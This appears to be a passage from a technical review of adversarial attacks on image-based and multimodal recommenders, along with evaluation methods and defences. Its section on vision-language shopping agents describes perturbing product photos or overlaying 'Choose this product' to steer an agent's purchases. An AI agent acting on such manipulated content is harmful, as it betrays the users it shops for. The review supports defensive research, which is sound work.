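| Attack | Amazon Men HR@5, VBPR | DVBPR | AMR | Tradesy HR@20, VBPR | DVBPR | AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0018 | 0.0099 | 0.0061 | 0.0058 |
| Insider | 0.0012 | 0.0003 | 0.0037 | 0.0122 | 0.0066 | 0.0069 |
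| SPAF | 0.0024 | 0.0006 | 0.0049 | 0.0137 | 0.0073 | 0.0076 |
| AUV-Fusion | 0.0205 | 0.0011 | 0.0095 | 0.0137 | 0.0076 | 0.0098 |

AUV-Fusion came first or practically tied for first in every comparison, and SPAF always beat both pixel attacks. AUV-Fusion led by a large margin only for VBPR on Amazon Men, where it put the average item into the top five of about 700 users, compared with 83 for SPAF. On DVBPR, AUV-Fusion reached about 37 users.

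The insider attack scored 0.0012, far below the 0.2678 that Liu and Larson measured on VBPR with the platform's real user vectors. The two tests used different items, so the comparison is approximate. Ling and colleagues don't specify whose user vectors the attack used in their black-box setting. They ran both pixel attacks for 100 epochs, whereas Liu and Larson ran the expert attack for 5,000 iterations, so the expert attack may have stopped early in Ling and colleagues' test.

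More seriously, the comparison has no row for the original photos, so a reader can't tell whether the pixel attacks promoted the items at all. The test with data from a different site suggests that they may not have. Preparing the insider and expert attacks on that data instead of the right dataset changed their HR@20 against VBPR by no more than about 7%. An attack that exploited users' tastes should have done worse after the switch, whereas photos with no real effect would score the same either way.

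AUV-Fusion's results are also hard to interpret without a row for the untouched photos. In an ablation on VBPR with Amazon Men, Ling and colleagues multiplied the perturbation by zero, so the photo was only encoded, noised and denoised. HR@5 was 0.0082, about seven times the insider attack's result. Either redrawing a photo promotes these items by itself, or the items already ranked about that well with their original photos and the pixel attacks pushed them down. The full attack reached 2.5 times the zero-perturbation figure, which is the better estimate of what the user preferences contributed. A tester should therefore include two controls, the untouched photo and a photo redrawn with no perturbation.

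Ling and colleagues also tested whether people could see the changes. They showed 100 volunteers 50 pairs of photos for five seconds each and asked which photo in each pair was the original. The volunteers' answers were closest to an even split for AUV-Fusion's photos.

### Poisoning images and text together

Recommenders built on multimodal language models process an item's description and picture together. Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *VENOMREC* that this weakens attacks on the picture alone, because the unaltered text still describes the product correctly. Their attack, VenomRec, changes both the picture and the text.

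The main target is VIP5, a recommender based on the language model T5. It generates recommendations from a user's history, which it receives as text tokens and CLIP image features. The attacker controls 0.1% of the users (about 39 in the Clothing data) and can change their histories, reviews and images. The attacker doesn't know the recommender's trained parameters but knows which public models it builds on.

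VenomRec averages the CLIP and T5 representations of popular items in the same category to get a target. It then alternates between changing the text and the image, using an attention map to find the words and image patches that most affect the combined representation. It replaces some of those words, moves the selected patches towards the target, and recomputes the map.

The image update looks like PGD, with a signed step followed by clipping to a budget:

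$$v_{r+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(v_r + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(d_r \odot m)\big) .$$

Here $m$ selects the patches. The attack chooses the direction $d_r$ by trying a few candidate changes and keeping the one that brings the item closest to the aim point, so $d_r$ isn't a gradient. Because $v$ holds patch features rather than pixels, the experiments don't show that a user could upload a photo with those features.

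The victim model is then fine-tuned on the altered data, which makes this a poisoning attack. Its results can't be compared with those for a photo swapped into an already trained model. The table gives the top-20 exposure rate for rarely bought items in what Guan and colleagues call the few-shot setting. "Random insertion" adds the item to the controlled users' histories without changing its content.

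| Attack | Clothing | Sports | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random insertion | 0.133 | 0.119 | 0.062 |
| Insider | 0.087 | 0.165 | 0.258 |
| Expert | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.320 |
| VenomRec | 0.717 | 0.584 | 0.867 |

Much of VenomRec's large lead doesn't come from the images. Guan and colleagues added its parts one at a time on Clothing. Placing the target beside popular items in the controlled users' histories, with no change to the target's content, gave 0.267, twice the expert attack's result. Altered images raised this by about 0.15 to 0.417, altered text raised it to 0.562, and coordinating the two raised it to 0.717. To compare the image step with the expert attack, a tester would have to put the expert attack's images into the same histories.

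With a larger T5 model on Toys, the histories were enough on their own. Random insertion reached 0.954 and VenomRec 0.965. The expert attack reached 0.886, less than random insertion, so the altered images gave no visible benefit. On Clothing with the same model, VenomRec kept a clear lead over the expert attack, at 0.485 to 0.261.

The effect also depends on how much data attackers control and how many items they promote at once. On Clothing, raising the share of users the attacker controlled from 0.05% to 0.7% raised exposure in the top five from about 0.03 to 0.85. Promoting five items at once instead of one cut exposure in the top 20 from 0.717 to 0.130.

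VenomRec's poisoned data also worked on DiffMM, a multimodal recommender that isn't built on a language model. Exposure in the top 20 reached 0.634 on Clothing, 0.887 on Sports and 0.896 on Toys. The attack transferred to a different architecture, but this is easier than transferring an altered photo to an already trained model, because DiffMM was trained on the poisoned data before the test.

### Shopping assistants that look at product photos

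A vision-language shopping assistant reads a product page or a screenshot and picks something to buy. Recent attacks on such assistants bring PGD back in nearly its original form. The objective is the probability that the assistant chooses the attacker's product $t$:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} P\big[f_\theta(X+\delta) = t\big] .$$

*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) optimizes product images with Auto-PGD and a budget of 8 levels to attack agents that operate a computer from what they see on the screen. One baseline attack targets the reasoning the model would write when selecting the product, and another matches the image's CLIP features to a text prompt. Both have the same pixel budget, which makes the comparison fairer than most of those on recommenders. Another baseline writes "Choose this product" on the picture, which is a useful control because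 a model that can read may obey visible text without any optimization.

When the assistant's weights are private, the attacker must again rely on transfer. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) assumes an attacker who sees only the agent's final answers. The attack uses PGD to exploit weaknesses in CLIP-type image encoders and also rewrites the product description without making false claims. The formula above is its stated objective for the image, but the attacker can't compute the gradient of that probability from final answers alone, so the gradient has to come from an encoder the attacker can run.

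*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studies a merchant who wants an assistant to buy a product that fails the user's criteria. The merchant computes gradients on open models and treats the deployed model as a black box. An agent that works from screenshots outputs click coordinates, so the merchant must also know from the screenshot or a stable page layout where the product will appear. Few sellers can count on knowing this, so the paper presents its setting as a controlled benchmark, not a claim about live shops.

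*Visual Persuasion* (2026) influences these models without pixel gradients, by editing the background and presentation of a product photo while leaving the product unchanged. The method revises each editing prompt using a model's critique. Comparing a photo perturbed with PGD to one edited this way would show how much the hidden perturbation adds beyond better photography.

Tests on assistants need a different baseline from tests on VBPR, where changing one product's photo leaves the other products' scores unchanged. An assistant that views several products together can rate the others differently when one photo changes. Its choice may also depend on where each product appears on the page. A tester should first run the unaltered page many times with the product in every position, then repeat these runs with the altered photo.

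## Checking whether a measured effect would hold on a platform

An offline test normally ends when the recommender ranks the altered photo. On a platform, software processes the upload before the recommender receives it, other models may reorder the list afterwards, and a person decides whether to click. The attack's effect can shrink at each step. It may also be small even in the offline test and look large only because of how the researchers measured it.

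### What happens to an uploaded image

Platforms commonly resize an upload, crop it to a standard shape and compress it, and each operation can remove part of a perturbation. A simple way to halve an image's width and height is to replace each 2 by 2 block of pixels with its average. Changes of +8, −8, +8 and −8 levels within a block cancel out, while a change of +8 to all four pixels remains. Cropping removes any perturbation in the margins and shifts the rest of the picture. JPEG represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of smooth and fine patterns and rounds the fine ones most coarsely, so it removes the most from noise that varies from pixel to pixel. Video formats such as H.264 use similar rounding and also predict parts of one frame from others.

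Many attack studies leave out the processing that a platform applies to uploaded images, such as compression. Anelli and colleagues assume that the attacker can replace images on the platform's own servers, so the altered files never go through an upload. The algorithm printed in Liu and Larson's paper has no compression step.

### A pixel attack on video covers

In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much processing matters on a short-video recommender, which has to rank new videos from their content before anyone has watched them. Their main dataset contains 19,738 videos and comments from 100,000 users. The recommender gets its image features from SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP.

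The study ran a white-box pixel attack on 60 cold videos. For each video, the attack targeted two cohorts, groups of users who share an interest (such as gaming) unrelated to the video. Reach is the share of a cohort's users who have the video in their top 500. The attack achieved a reach of 91.5% before processing and 0.6% after. Unedited videos in the study's main experiment had a reach of 1.5%.

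The simulated platform draws its settings at random from these ranges:

- H.264 compression with a constant rate factor of 23 to 35, where higher values compress more
- rescaling to a width of 540 to 1,080 pixels
- a crop to the 9:16 shape of a phone screen, half of the time
- JPEG compression with a quality of 60 to 90

A pilot study of visible edits used fixed settings instead (a rate factor of 28, 540 pixels and JPEG quality 70). The paper doesn't specify which settings it used for the pixel attack, and its text doesn't give a pixel budget or number of steps. It describes including the processing in the optimization only for the study's other attack, so the pixel attack was probably fitted to the unprocessed cover. An attacker who expects compression would include it in the optimization.

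### Averaging gradients over random processing

The attacker can't know which settings the platform will use for a particular upload. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, deal with this kind of uncertainty by maximizing an average, a method they call expectation over transformation. For a recommendation score $s$, the objective becomes

$$\max_{X'\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[s(\tau(X'))\big] ,$$

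where $\tau$ is one random combination of resizing, cropping and compression, and $S$ is the set of photos within the budget. At each PGD step, the attacker draws $m$ combinations, computes the gradient through each one and averages the results:

$$X^{k+1} = \Pi_S\Big(X^{k} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_X\, s(\tau_j(X^{k}))\Big)\Big) .$$

Suppose a pixel has a gradient of 5 on the unprocessed photo, but −1, −3, 2 and −4 under four random draws. Ordinary PGD brightens the pixel, while the new method darkens it because the average over the four draws is −1.5. Each step of the new method takes roughly $m$ times as much computation.

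Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photos, using random rescaling, rotation, shifts, brightness changes and noise. They put each altered photo through 1,000 new random transformations, and on average the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. A wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation. Their optimizer penalized visible change instead of enforcing a fixed limit, so the result doesn't show that changes of up to 8 brightness levels would be enough.

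Compression includes a rounding step whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker also has to compute the gradient through a smooth approximation. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) does this for JPEG when attacking ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two networks that convert pictures, text and sound into comparable vectors. The attack moves a picture's vector towards that of an unrelated label, with a budget of 16. In the table, alignment measures how closely the two vectors match.

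| Attack optimized for | Image tested | ImageBind, success | ImageBind, alignment | AudioCLIP, success | AudioCLIP, alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed image | uncompressed | 100% | 0.77 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Uncompressed image | JPEG | 5% | 0.17 | 27% | 0.07 |
| JPEG | uncompressed | 72% | 0.36 | 98% | 0.23 |
| JPEG | JPEG | 88% | 0.40 | 94% | 0.21 |

Compressing only the ordinary attack's images would have suggested that JPEG stops the attack on ImageBind. Optimizing the attack through the compression restored most of its success, but only about half of the alignment. The classifier still chose the attacker's label because that label only had to match the image better than the other labels did. A VBPR score, however, rises in proportion to how far the features move in the user's preferred direction, so losing half of that movement could keep an item out of the top 20.

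Some perturbations survive JPEG compression well. *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* (2025) alters photos so that a multimodal model can't work out where they were taken. Lowering the JPEG quality from 95 to 75 had almost no effect on this protection, and lowering it to 50 had little. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of such protective perturbations, reports that JPEG erases raw pixel noise, so later methods place the change in frequency bands that survive.

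None of these experiments used a recommender, so they don't contradict Wang and colleagues. But they show why the fall to 0.6% doesn't settle whether a pixel attack optimized through H.264, cropping and JPEG together could promote a video, or how large a budget it would need. A tester could find out by repeating the attack with averaged gradients at several budgets, then measuring reach on new random draws. The 0.6% figure also shouldn't be applied to product photos, which don't normally pass through a video codec.

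The unaltered photo has to go through the same processing as the perturbed one. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), JPEG compression and blur made the detectors less accurate even without an attack. A recommender may likewise rank a compressed photo differently from the original, and a tester who compresses only the perturbed photo could mistake that difference for an effect of the perturbation.

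### Visible edits and the random control

Wang and colleagues also tested REAP, a black-box attack that does not hide its changes. It can recolour or crop the cover, add a caption or sticker to it, and append three hashtags to the title. A language model proposes captions of two to five words, based on titles popular with the target cohort.

REAP tries 120 random combinations of edits and keeps the best. It then makes 80 more attempts, adjusting details such as the caption's position, size and colour with CMA-ES, a search method that needs no gradients. For each attempt, it averages the change in rank over 500 users and four random draws of the platform's processing, which favours edits that survive the processing. Wang and colleagues then measure the chosen edit on 1,000 other users with new draws. Reusing the first 500 users would exaggerate the gain, because the best of 200 attempts would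 have scored highest partly by happening to suit those users.

The main experiment used 300 cold videos and three cohorts. The table gives the average rise in rank as a percentage of the catalogue. The hybrid recommender adds learned item vectors for videos that already have interactions.

| | SigLIP | CLIP | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAP, target cohort | 32.0 | 34.3 | 19.3 |
| REAP, users outside the target cohorts | 25.6 | 26.2 | 9.3 |
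| Same search with random words | 25.7 | 26.3 | 12.2 |
| Reach before and after REAP | 1.5% → 15.2% | 1.1% → 17.0% | 1.7% → 7.9% |

The search using gaming captions gained 32.0 points on SigLIP, and the same search using random words from the dataset's titles gained 25.7, so the choice of words accounts for only 6.3 points. The video also rose almost as much for users outside the target cohorts. Evidently, many kinds of added text raise a video's ranking regardless of their meaning, so a platform that removed only misleading captions would miss most of the effect.

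The control keeps REAP's placements, styles and number of attempts, so it isolates the effect of the words' meaning. It doesn't measure what a creator would gain from one random caption without any search, but a tester could estimate that by applying random combinations of edits and averaging the results instead of keeping the best. Simply enhancing the cover gained nothing in the pilot study, which suggests that neither ordinary retouching nor the processing itself explains the gain.

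PGD experiments need similar controls. Comparing the attack with random noise of the same budget shows how much the optimization contributes. If the attack imitates a popular product, repeating it with a randomly chosen product to imitate shows whether popularity matters.

REAP's result depends on 400,000 exact ranks (200 attempts, each with 500 users and four draws), and creators rarely have that access. The edit still gained 24.0 points when Wang and colleagues chose it using a substitute recommender instead. The comparison with the pixel attack is uneven because REAP may also change the title, has no pixel budget and takes the processing into account. Still, the comparison shows that a platform can't rule out manipulation just because its compression removes pixel noise.

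### Whether people notice, and whether they click

A pixel budget is only loosely related to what people see. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two photos in small windows. For windows $x$ and $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)} ,$$

where $\mu$ is a window's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two windows. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by values near zero. The score for the whole photo is the average over all windows.

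Cohen and colleagues, who used this average to choose their 20-step limit, noticed noise mostly on plain white backgrounds. The formula explains why. With the usual $c_2$ of 58.5, noise that has a standard deviation of 5 levels and leaves the average brightness unchanged lowers SSIM to $58.5/(25+58.5)$, or 0.70, in a perfectly plain window. The same noise lowers it only to 0.99 in a textured window with a standard deviation of 30. A high average can therefore hide an obvious patch of noise, so a tester should also check the lowest SSIM values within each photo.

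The test should use the picture that shoppers will see. A feature extractor often works on a much smaller version, and noise that is hard to see at that size can look blotchy when someone enlarges the photo for a product page.

SSIM is also little help in judging visible edits. A caption completely changes the part of the cover it occupies, but viewers may accept it as ordinary design. Wang and colleagues assume their edits are realistic because creators already use such tools, but they didn't ask people to rate the edits.

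The test by Ling and colleagues, in which volunteers tried to pick out the original photos, comes closer to human judgement. A score of 0.5 means that people chose the original and the altered photo equally often. An average of 0.5 over many pairs doesn't prove that people couldn't tell the photos apart, because the average would also be 0.5 if everyone picked the altered photo in half of the pairs and the original in the rest. Results for individual pairs would reveal this. Shoppers never see the original next to the altered photo, so in that respect the test is stricter than real life.

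Neither SSIM nor asking people to pick the original image measures whether they want the product. Liu and Larson acknowledge that an impression of low quality might affect clicks, but they measured only rankings and scores, as did Cohen, Ling and Wang and their colleagues. Suppose an attack raises the number of users who see an item from 100 to 1,000, but cuts the share who click from 4% to 1%. The item gets 10 clicks instead of 4, a 2.5-fold increase from a tenfold rise in exposure. If the noise put everyone off, the extra exposure would be worthless. The change in click rate can't be estimated from these studies.

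### Huge percentages and few users

A cold item starts with almost no exposure, so a small gain can look enormous as a percentage. Ling and colleagues describe AUV-Fusion's HR@5 on Amazon Men as orders of magnitude higher than that of the insider and expert attacks. AUV-Fusion's HR@5 is 0.02047 and the expert attack's is 0.00021, a ratio of 97. These figures correspond to about 700 users (2%) and 7 users (0.02%). If the expert attack had reached one user instead of seven, the ratio would have been about 700 with no change in AUV-Fusion's result.

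The number of users is therefore easier to interpret than the ratio, provided that the baseline is the untouched photo and not another attack.

A small spread can also be misleading. Ling and colleagues report 0.02047 with a spread of only 0.00002, which amounts to less than one user. The spread presumably comes from repeated runs on the same ten items, so it doesn't indicate how the attack would do on ten others. Wang and colleagues resample both the training runs and the attacked videos, so their intervals cover both sources of variation.

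### Moving up without entering the list

An average rise in rank, like an average rise in score, may not move an item into the part of the list that users see. REAP's average rise of 32.0 percentage points is about 6,300 places in a catalogue of 19,738 videos. A video that moves from the 90% position to the 58% position gains as much as one that moves from 33% to 1%, but only the video at 1% enters the top 500, which is the top 2.5% of the catalogue. After the attack, the attacked video was in the top 500 for 15.2% of the cohort's users. Those users wouldn't necessarily see it, since few people look through 500 recommendations.

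The category hit ratio of Anelli and colleagues counts the places a whole category of products takes in recommendation lists. If sandals gain 1,000 places, a single pair could account for all of them. A seller who wants to know the effect on her own pair of sandals needs the hit ratio for that particular pair.

### Too few competitors

Some researchers save computation by ranking each item against a small random sample of the catalogue. Krichene and Rendle (2021), in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, show that this can badly distort results. When they took an item that ranks 100th out of 10,000 and ranked it against only 99 randomly chosen items, it was in the top 10 essentially every time.

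If an item has rank $r$ among $n$, each random competitor beats it with probability $(r-1)/(n-1)$. With $m$ competitors drawn with replacement, its rank in the sample is

$$\tilde r = 1 + \mathrm{Binomial}\Big(m,\ \frac{r-1}{n-1}\Big) .$$

For the item in 100th place, this probability is about 0.01, so on average one of the 99 competitors ranks above it. Suppose an attack lifts an item from 5,000th place to 100th. The true HR@10 stays at 0 because the item is still outside every user's top 10. The sampled HR@10, however, rises from almost 0 to almost 1, so the attack seems to work perfectly.

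Krichene and Rendle suggest converting the sampled rank back to an estimate for the full catalogue:

$$\hat r = 1 + \frac{(n-1)(\tilde r - 1)}{m} .$$

This removes the bias from the estimated rank but doesn't restore the detail lost by sampling. With 99 sampled competitors and 10,000 items, a sampled rank of 1 gives an estimated rank of 1, and a sampled rank of 2 gives 102. No estimate can fall between these, so the sample is too coarse to measure entry into the top 10. Krichene and Rendle recommend avoiding sampling wherever possible.

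*Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation* (2023) finds that measuring accuracy over the full catalogue with observed data significantly underestimated how effective every algorithm was, and that sampling the candidates improved the estimate. This is a reason to be careful when measuring whether recommendations are good. It matters much less when measuring an attack, because the tester only needs to know where one particular item ranks, which the recommender can compute exactly.

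### Stages before and after the visual model

Liu and Larson used BPR to select candidates for each user, which makes their test harder than one with the same number of random items. But the cold item was included among the candidates without BPR having to select it. If a platform includes a new item among the candidates for only some users, the overall hit ratio can't exceed the share of users for whom it does so. For example, the insider attack on VBPR reached an HR@5 of 0.2678 on Amazon Men. If the item had been a candidate for only 10% of users, and the hit ratio among them had been the same, the overall hit ratio would have been about 0.027.

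Later stages can reduce the effect again. Wang and colleagues list the lack of a second-stage ranker among their study's limits. On a platform with such a stage, their top 500 would be closer to a list of candidates than to what the user sees. The next model might rely on other information, such as recent clicks, or limit how many similar videos appear together. It might also use the same cover and rank the edited video higher again, so a tester can't assume that more stages always weaken an attack. If the offline copy includes the later stages, the tester should measure the item's position after each one. Otherwise, the result applies only to the stages tested.

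### What a report should state

- The number of attacked items and users, how the researchers chose them, and the size of the catalogue
- The share and number of users who get the item in their top $K$, with the untouched photo, a control edit and the attacked photo
- An uncertainty range that covers different items as well as repeated runs
- The upload processing, its settings, and whether the attack optimized through it
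- The pixel budget, the visibility of the change in the displayed photo, and whether anyone measured clicks
- How the competing items were selected, whether the attacked item had to qualify as a candidate, and which later stages were missing

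## Defending a recommender and testing the defence

A platform can train its recommender on attacked inputs, clean or screen photos before scoring them, or limit how much a seller's picture can add to a score. Any of these may make recommendations less accurate, take more computing time or push honest sellers down the ranking. Some published tests use attacks that are not adapted to the defence, so they don't show what a seller who knew about it could do.

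### Training on worst-case features

Tang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, built Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation (AMR) on top of VBPR. During training, AMR adds a perturbation $\Delta_i$ to the feature vector of each item's photo. Its objective is

$$\min_{\Theta}\ \max_{\Delta}\ L(\Theta) + \lambda L'(\Theta,\Delta), \qquad \lVert\Delta_i\rVert_2 \le \epsilon .$$

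$L$ is the BPR loss, the negative of the objective that BPR training maximizes. $L'$ is the same loss with perturbed features and no penalty on large parameters, and $\lambda$ is the weight on $L'$. The inner maximization searches for the feature changes that do most to make the model misorder the two items in a training triple. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters $\Theta$ to keep the items in the right order despite those changes.

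Tang and colleagues solve the inner problem with a single step of length $\epsilon$ along the gradient. That looks weak compared with PGD, but for one training triple it is exact. AMR's score is $\gamma_u^{T}(\gamma_i + \mathbf{E}f_i)$, so its slope with respect to the features is the fixed vector $w_u = \mathbf{E}^{T}\gamma_u$. The most damaging change moves the chosen item's features by $\epsilon$ against $w_u$ and the other item's by $\epsilon$ along it, and the loss becomes

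$$-\ln\sigma\big(\hat x_{u,i}-\hat x_{u,j} - 2\epsilon\lVert w_u\rVert\big) .$$

One gradient step finds this change, and further steps would not improve it. When an item appears in several triples of a batch, the step is only approximately the best. Training on this loss pushes the model to widen the gap between the two scores or to shrink $\lVert w_u\rVert$, which is the most that a feature change of length 1 can move a score.

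On Amazon data, a feature perturbation of length 0.1 cut NDCG@10 by 30.4% for VBPR and 5.3% for AMR. At length 0.2, the drops were 67.7% and 20.2%. AMR was also more accurate without any perturbation, with a hit ratio in the top ten of 0.1864 compared with 0.1747 for VBPR. Its main drawback was slower training, with each pass through the data taking about three times as long.

### Why pixel attacks get through

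Tang and colleagues decided against perturbing pixels because they would have had to train the extractor along with the recommender, which risks overfitting on sparse purchase data. They would also have had to backpropagate through the extractor for every perturbation. AMR therefore leaves the extractor as easy to fool as before.

The budgets differ too. Tang and colleagues' AMR was most accurate with an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 on one dataset and 1 on the other, while Anelli and colleagues' PGD attack, with a pixel budget of 8, moved ResNet-50 features a distance of about 17. Suppose the features are on the same scale, $\lVert w_u\rVert$ is 0.2 and $\epsilon$ is 1. AMR then trains against score changes of up to 0.2 per item. If an attack moves a photo's features by 17 in a direction whose cosine with $w_u$ is 0.3, the score changes by $0.2 \times 17 \times 0.3 = 1.02$, about five times as much.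 PGD's repeated steps help the attacker by exploiting the feature extractor, which AMR's training does not change.

Liu and Larson ran their three item-promotion attacks on AMR. The table gives HR@5 for cold items, with their VBPR results for comparison.

| Photo | Amazon Men, VBPR | Amazon Men, AMR | Tradesy, VBPR | Tradesy, AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | 0.0022 | 0.0013 |
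| Insider attack | 0.2678 | 0.7476 | 0.0783 | 0.2858 |
| Expert attack | 0.0150 | 0.0185 | 0.0048 | 0.0039 |
| Semantic attack | 0.0027 | 0.0007 | 0.0048 | 0.0047 |

The insider attack worked about three times as well on AMR as on VBPR, although AMR was the more accurate recommender. On Amazon Men, AMR's HR@5 for users' real purchases was 0.0289, compared with 0.0191 for VBPR.

According to their formula, Liu and Larson's AMR perturbs the model's parameters during training, while the original perturbs the image features, which weakens the comparison. But Anelli and colleagues' category attacks also succeeded against AMR, so the conclusion doesn't depend on Liu and Larson's version alone.

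### Compressing every photo

Liu and Larson also tried to remove the perturbations from the photos of 100 attacked cold items, using JPEG compression at five strengths and bit-depth reduction at six. Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of fewer levels. Five bits leave 32 levels about 8 brightness steps apart, so much of a perturbation that changes values by up to 32 steps survives, while two bits leave only 4 levels, 85 steps apart.

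A treatment counted as successful if it brought the attacked photos' HR@5 down to that of the original photos. Against the insider attack, treatment succeeded for only one of the six combinations of recommender and dataset, DVBPR on Tradesy. The expert attack was easier to stop, and on VBPR both treatments eventually succeeded on both datasets.

The strongest settings would be useless in practice because, as Liu and Larson point out, a picture with two or three bits per colour, or compressed to a tenth of its size, contains little or no information about the item. A platform would have to degrade every photo because it doesn't know which ones a seller has altered. The attacks also didn't account for compression, and an attacker who included it in the optimization could probably do better.

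### Rebuilding photos and flagging suspicious ones

Yin and colleagues put two networks in front of the recommender. A denoising network reconstructs every uploaded photo, and a detection network checks whether the upload contained a perturbation. The platform doesn't need to retrain its recommender.

The denoiser learns from pairs of clean and attacked versions of the same photo. Its training loss penalizes differences between the redrawn and the clean photo, both in the pixels and in ResNet-50's intermediate features. The loss includes the features because a perturbation that is faint in the pixels grows as it passes through the extractor. When in use, the system also shrinks each redrawn photo to a random size between 212 and 224 pixels and pads it back to 224.

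The detector turns the uploaded photo and the redrawn one into vectors of 128 numbers. It is trained to give clean and redrawn photos vectors that are close together, and attacked photos vectors that are farther from both. If the distance between the two photos' vectors exceeds 0.2, the system flags the upload.

In the main experiment, the attacker tries to make the recommendations worse rather than promote an item. The attacker alters the photos of both the item a user chose and the items competing with it, which no single seller could do. The table shows the share of users whose test purchase stayed in the top ten of 101 items on Amazon Men, with a pixel budget of 16.

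| Photos | VBPR | AMR | Denoiser | Denoiser with random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.4261 | 0.4265 | 0.4260 | 0.4257 |
| FGSM | 0.0286 | 0.0262 | 0.4103 | 0.4090 |
| PGD | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0892 | 0.2719 |

AMR gave no protection. The denoiser barely reduced accuracy on clean photos and reversed nearly all of FGSM's effect. Against PGD, it left the recommender slightly worse than a random ordering, which would score 0.099, and only the random resizing restored a useful part of the accuracy.

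Some of the published numbers should be read with caution. On clean Amazon Men photos, the reported HR@5 of 0.3122 implies an NDCG@5 of at least 0.121, because even a hit in fifth place earns a credit of 0.387, but the table gives 0.1123. Apart from rounding, every DVBPR result is also 1.112 times the matching VBPR result, on both datasets, under both attacks and with every defence. Separate experiments on a different network would be unlikely to produce such a constant ratio, so the DVBPR rows shouldn't count as independent evidence.

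Yin and colleagues also tested attacks that promote items. With a pixel budget of 32, the defence cut the average score gain from 7.13 to 0.32 for Liu and Larson's insider attack and from 11.67 to 1.58 for the PGD category attack. They measured only scores here, not ranks.

None of these tests involved an attacker who knew about the defence. Yin and colleagues gave the attacker the recommender, the extractor and the interaction data, but computed the perturbations without the denoiser or the detector. They also trained and tested the denoiser on the same two methods, FGSM and PGD. The results show that the system can remove the kinds of perturbation it was trained on, but they don't show that a seller couldn't get past it.

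### Training on images and text together

Xian and colleagues presented Untargeted Adversarial Training with Multimodal Coordination (UAT-MC), a defence, at the IJCAI conference in 2026. It extends AMR's approach to recommenders that use both pictures and descriptions. Like the researchers' own attack, it assumes an attacker who has full knowledge of the recommender and can change the stored image and text vectors by up to 10%.

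When an attacker promotes an item to many users at once, different users tend to dominate the image gradient and the text gradient. Xian and colleagues measured the overlap between the most influential users for each gradient by dividing the number in both groups by the number in at least one. Two groups of 100 with 50 members in common would score $50/150 = 0.33$. The average overlap ranged from 0.262 to 0.575 across six combinations of dataset and model. The image and text perturbations may therefore promote the item to different people, and training against a poorly coordinated attack could leave the model unprepared for a better coordinated one.

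UAT-MC adds a term that rewards agreement between the two gradients. With $g^v$ and $g^t$ for the gradients of the perturbed BPR loss $L'$ with respect to the image and text perturbations, the inner step maximizes

$$L' + \alpha\big[\cos(g^{v}_{i}, g^{t}_{i}) + \cos(g^{v}_{j}, g^{t}_{j})\big]$$

for the chosen item $i$ and the other item $j$. It takes one gradient step and scales the result to the full budget. The outer step then minimizes the ordinary loss plus $\lambda L'$, as in AMR. A cosine exists only between vectors of equal length, so the code has to apply the perturbations at a point where the image and text vectors have the same number of entries.

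The test attack was stronger than the one used in training. Xian and colleagues ran PGD for 10 steps, each one eighth of the budget, to promote 100 items one at a time. Each item had only five interactions. They tested two recommenders, VBPR and MMGCN. MMGCN is a graph neural network that passes image and text information between users and items along recorded interactions. The table gives the average share of users with the attacked item in their top 50. "Uncoordinated" is the same training without the cosine term.

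| Dataset and model | Before attack, undefended | PGD, undefended | PGD, uncoordinated | PGD, UAT-MC | Loss of NDCG@10 with UAT-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby, VBPR | 0.667% | 4.111% | 2.450% | 1.544% | 6% |
| Baby, MMGCN | 0.622% | 3.399% | 0.515% | 0.519% | 16% |
| Sports, VBPR | 0.025% | 7.253% | 0.029% | 0.026% | 12% |
| Sports, MMGCN | 0.024% | 0.572% | 0.044% | 0.041% | 16% |
| Clothing, VBPR | 0.036% | 1.419% | 0.306% | 0.038% | 13% |
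| Clothing, MMGCN | 0.014% | 9.035% | 0.035% | 0.032% | 7% |

For MMGCN on Clothing, PGD put the average item into the lists of about 3,560 of 39,387 users (about 9%), up from about 6 users before the attack. With the defence, the attacked item reached about 13 users. FGSM had reached 1.886% of users on the undefended model, so PGD's extra steps made a large difference. They made little difference on VBPR, where PGD reached 1.419% of users and FGSM reached 1.335%, as one would expect from a score that is linear in the features.

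Most of the protection came from the adversarial training itself. Coordination helped greatly only for VBPR on Clothing, and that result is hard to explain. For a single training triple and a linear score, the direction of each gradient doesn't depend on the perturbation, so no perturbation can change the cosine. With a linear score, coordination can have an effect only when a batch contains the same item several times. A repeat of the comparison should use the same $\lambda$ and stopping rule for both versions, in case one of these caused the difference.

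The protection also depends on how well the defender guesses the attacker's budget. Xian and colleagues trained VBPR on Sports with a budget of 2.5% and attacked it using FGSM with a budget of 10%. The hit rate rose to about 140 times its starting value, compared with about 260 times for the undefended model. When they trained with a budget of 10%, the same attack raised the hit rate by only 10%. They did not test larger attacks or altered photos.

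### The same defences against visible edits

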